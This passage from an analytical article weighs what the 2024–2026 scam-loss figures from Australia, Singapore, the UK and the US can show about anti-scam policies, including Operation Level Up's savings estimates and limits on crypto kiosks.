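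An Australian Bureau of Statistics survey gives some support to Australia's complaint data. It found that 2.7% of people had experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer people than the year before. A change in how many victims file reports can't explain that result, because the Bureau asked people directly. But the survey measured the number of victims, not the money they lost, and more than half of the drop came from phishing.

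Losses rose 7.8% in 2025, but some of that increase may come from new banks joining the banks' data exchange, one of the centre's main sources. The exchange no longer discloses which banks contribute, so outsiders can't check. Losses from investment, romance and remote access scams all fell, and the increase came mainly from the "other" category, which grew by 50%.

Reports of scams by phone call were 74% lower in 2025 than in 2021, but another consumer group, CHOICE, warns in *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* that criminals are moving to online contact methods that the framework doesn't cover.

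### Singapore's police powers

Since December 2024, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has required banks and telecom companies to cover some phishing losses if they fail to carry out certain duties. Since July 1, 2025, the country's Protection from Scams Act has let police order banks to restrict a person's account if police believe that person is about to pay a scammer, even if the person insists on paying.

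Reported losses fell 17.9%, from S$1,112.4 million in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports another 17.9% drop, to S$410.6 million, in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025.

The new police power explains little of the early improvement, because the number of scam cases had already fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, before the power existed. Police had issued only two restriction orders by August 21 of that year, Fintech News Singapore reported. The threat of an order may persuade some people to stop, but two orders can't have had much direct effect on national losses.

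The liability framework is also too narrow to explain most of the later fall. Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, which accounts for less than a quarter of the total decrease. The framework was in force during both periods.

Singapore took many other measures against scams at the same time. Police ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams and disrupted 52,200 malicious websites in the first half of 2026. Courts have been able to sentence scammers to caning since the end of 2025. The police say that multiple factors contributed, and no one can tell from their figures how much each one did.

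The 2025 drop in losses also followed an unusually bad year. Losses had risen by 70.6% in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024*, and in 2025 they were still 40% above their 2023 level.

Revisions could considerably change the figure for the first half of 2026. Police first put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised this to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). They later raised the figure for the first half of 2025 from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million, which reduced that period's decline from 12.6% to 4.3%. If the 2026 figure rises by the same percentage as the 2025 figure did, the latest drop will be 10% instead of 17.9%. If it rises by the same percentage as the 2024 figure did, losses will have increased by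 11%.

Some scammers have avoided bank controls by asking for gold. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reported at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder for the authorities to trace. Police figures still include these losses if victims report them, so the shift to gold can't by itself explain the fall.

### The same AI tools, different trends

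Scammers could use much the same chatbots and voice-cloning tools against people in all of these countries, yet in 2024 reported losses fell by 26% in Australia and rose by 33% in the United States. AI may have made scams more effective in both places, but something else must have outweighed that effect in Australia.

Losses to impersonation scams, which Winters lists among those that AI makes easy, have fallen in the UK. People posing as the police, a bank or another organisation took £178 million in 2022 and £92 million in 2025. In the United States, losses to government impersonation doubled between 2023 and 2025. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payments helped reduce British losses. British banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the recipient's account, which can expose an impostor even when the message or voice is convincing.

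British losses to investment and romance scams reached record highs in 2025, though. Winters also lists these scams, so the UK figures don't show that AI is harmless. They fit the idea that a bank can stop some payments whether or not AI wrote the message, but has more trouble when the customer wants to pay the person named on the account.

Frontier Economics thinks AI would probably have pushed British fraud higher without the refund rule, but couldn't estimate by how much. Better defences in Australia may also have led scammers to target Americans instead, which would explain part of both the fall in Australian losses and the rise in American ones. National figures can't rule this out, so they may overstate how much a rule would reduce scams worldwide.

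### Operation Level Up

In January 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up, which looks for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and contacts them directly to warn them before they send more money. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that the Secret Service supports the programme and that 77% of the people notified by June 2025 hadn't known they were being scammed.

| Running total | People notified | Estimated savings | Savings per person |
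|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | more than 4,300 | $285 million | about $66,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | nearly $401 million | about $62,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 9,000 | $562 million | about $62,000 |

The January figures come from Dolor (2025), in *'Operation Level-Up'*, and the April ones from IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. An estimate of this kind depends on three numbers:

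prevented loss = people warned × share who stop because of the warning × further amount each would have paid

Investigators can count the people they warn and see whether they stop paying, but not whether they would have stopped anyway, perhaps after running out of money or failing to make a withdrawal. The amount saved is the hardest to measure because it depends on payments that never happened. Dolor describes one victim who was planning to invest another $1 million. Counting that full amount would add as much to the total as 16 average victims, though the victim might not have invested it.

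If all the savings came from the 77% who didn't know about the scam, each of them would have had to lose about another $81,000 without the FBI's warning. That is possible, since the average investment scam complaint to IC3 in 2025 involved $118,500, but it is a lot to assume about people who had often paid large sums already. If half of them would have stopped paying on their own, the savings would be closer to $280 million.

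Other agencies' figures show that loss estimates depend heavily on the method used. The Singapore Police Force's *Third joint operation by police and cryptocurrency exchanges* (2026) reports that in June 2026 police and exchanges warned more than 130 victims and prevented over S$2.9 million in potential losses. That is about S$22,000 per person, roughly a quarter of the FBI's figure, though the operation also covered job and impersonation scams.

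Australia's anti-scam centre uses a cruder method for scam websites. It credits its removal service with A$89.4 million in avoided losses, or about A$12,000 for each site removed, based on the average loss people report per website. This method assumes that each site would have taken that much more if it had stayed up, and that the scammers didn't replace it with another.

Operation Level Up very likely saves people money, because most of those it reaches don't know they are being scammed. The $562 million estimate of those savings is much less well supported. A better estimate would compare people the FBI warned immediately with similar people it warned a few weeks later, using blockchain records to see how much the second group paid in the meantime.

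An FBI official told WMAR-2 News that the programme prevented over $200 million in losses in 2025. Even if that figure is accurate, reported losses to investment scams that year were more than 40 times as large, at $8.6 billion.

### Did cuts at federal agencies raise losses?

Winters blames part of the increase in losses on cuts at federal consumer and financial protection agencies, which he says interrupted progress against scammers. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told staff to stop most of their work. In March the bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing three large banks and the operator of the payment service Zelle of failing to protect customers from fraud. In July Congress lowered the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half.

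The timing doesn't support Winters's argument very well. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 33% in 2024, before the cuts, so any progress officials were making didn't show in the totals. Growth slowed to 26% in 2025, the year the cuts began. A change could still be hidden in these numbers, because the growth in losses inside the country is so uncertain.

One year is also a short time for such cuts to affect losses. The bureau doesn't pursue the criminals who run scams. Weaker supervision might lead banks to refund fewer victims or spend less on fraud checks, but probably only gradually, and refunding fewer victims wouldn't change how much scammers took.

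A more useful test would compare banks just above and just below $10 billion in assets, because the bureau supervises the larger ones and other regulators examine the smaller ones. If the bureau's cuts mattered, fraud losses should have grown faster, or refunds fallen further, at the larger banks. Without that comparison, Winters's claim is plausible for some victims, but there is little evidence that it explains the national increase in 2025.

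### What could work in Wisconsin

States can regulate cryptocurrency kiosks, which turn cash into cryptocurrency, and can let banks delay suspicious payments by older customers. Wisconsin's loss figures would be a poor way to judge either measure.

Australia's experience suggests that kiosk limits target a real problem. Its financial intelligence agency estimates that 85% of the heaviest kiosk users were scam victims or were moving money for criminals. The agency limited cash transactions to A$5,000 and required scam warnings. In Tasmania, police found that all 15 of the heaviest users were victims. Together they had lost A$2.5 million, but only about A$900,000 through kiosks, so even a complete ban would have left scammers with other ways to take most of the money. The agency says kiosk operators now intervene earlier, but it gives no figures for losses before and after the limit.

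A similar limit in Wisconsin could work without clearly changing the state's total. Even a 21% reduction, which the British refund rule appears to have achieved, would lower the state's reported losses by only about $41 million. Seven thefts the size of the one from the Oregon city government would fully offset that reduction.

Bank holds for older customers would be just as hard to judge from complaints, because that group's reported losses also depend on how many complainants give their age. Banks could instead record how many payments they delayed, how many customers then cancelled them, and how many of the payments that went ahead turned out to be scams. Kiosk operators could publish the number of refund requests before and after a limit took effect. Those counts would be small, but they would measure the payments the rules are supposed to stop.
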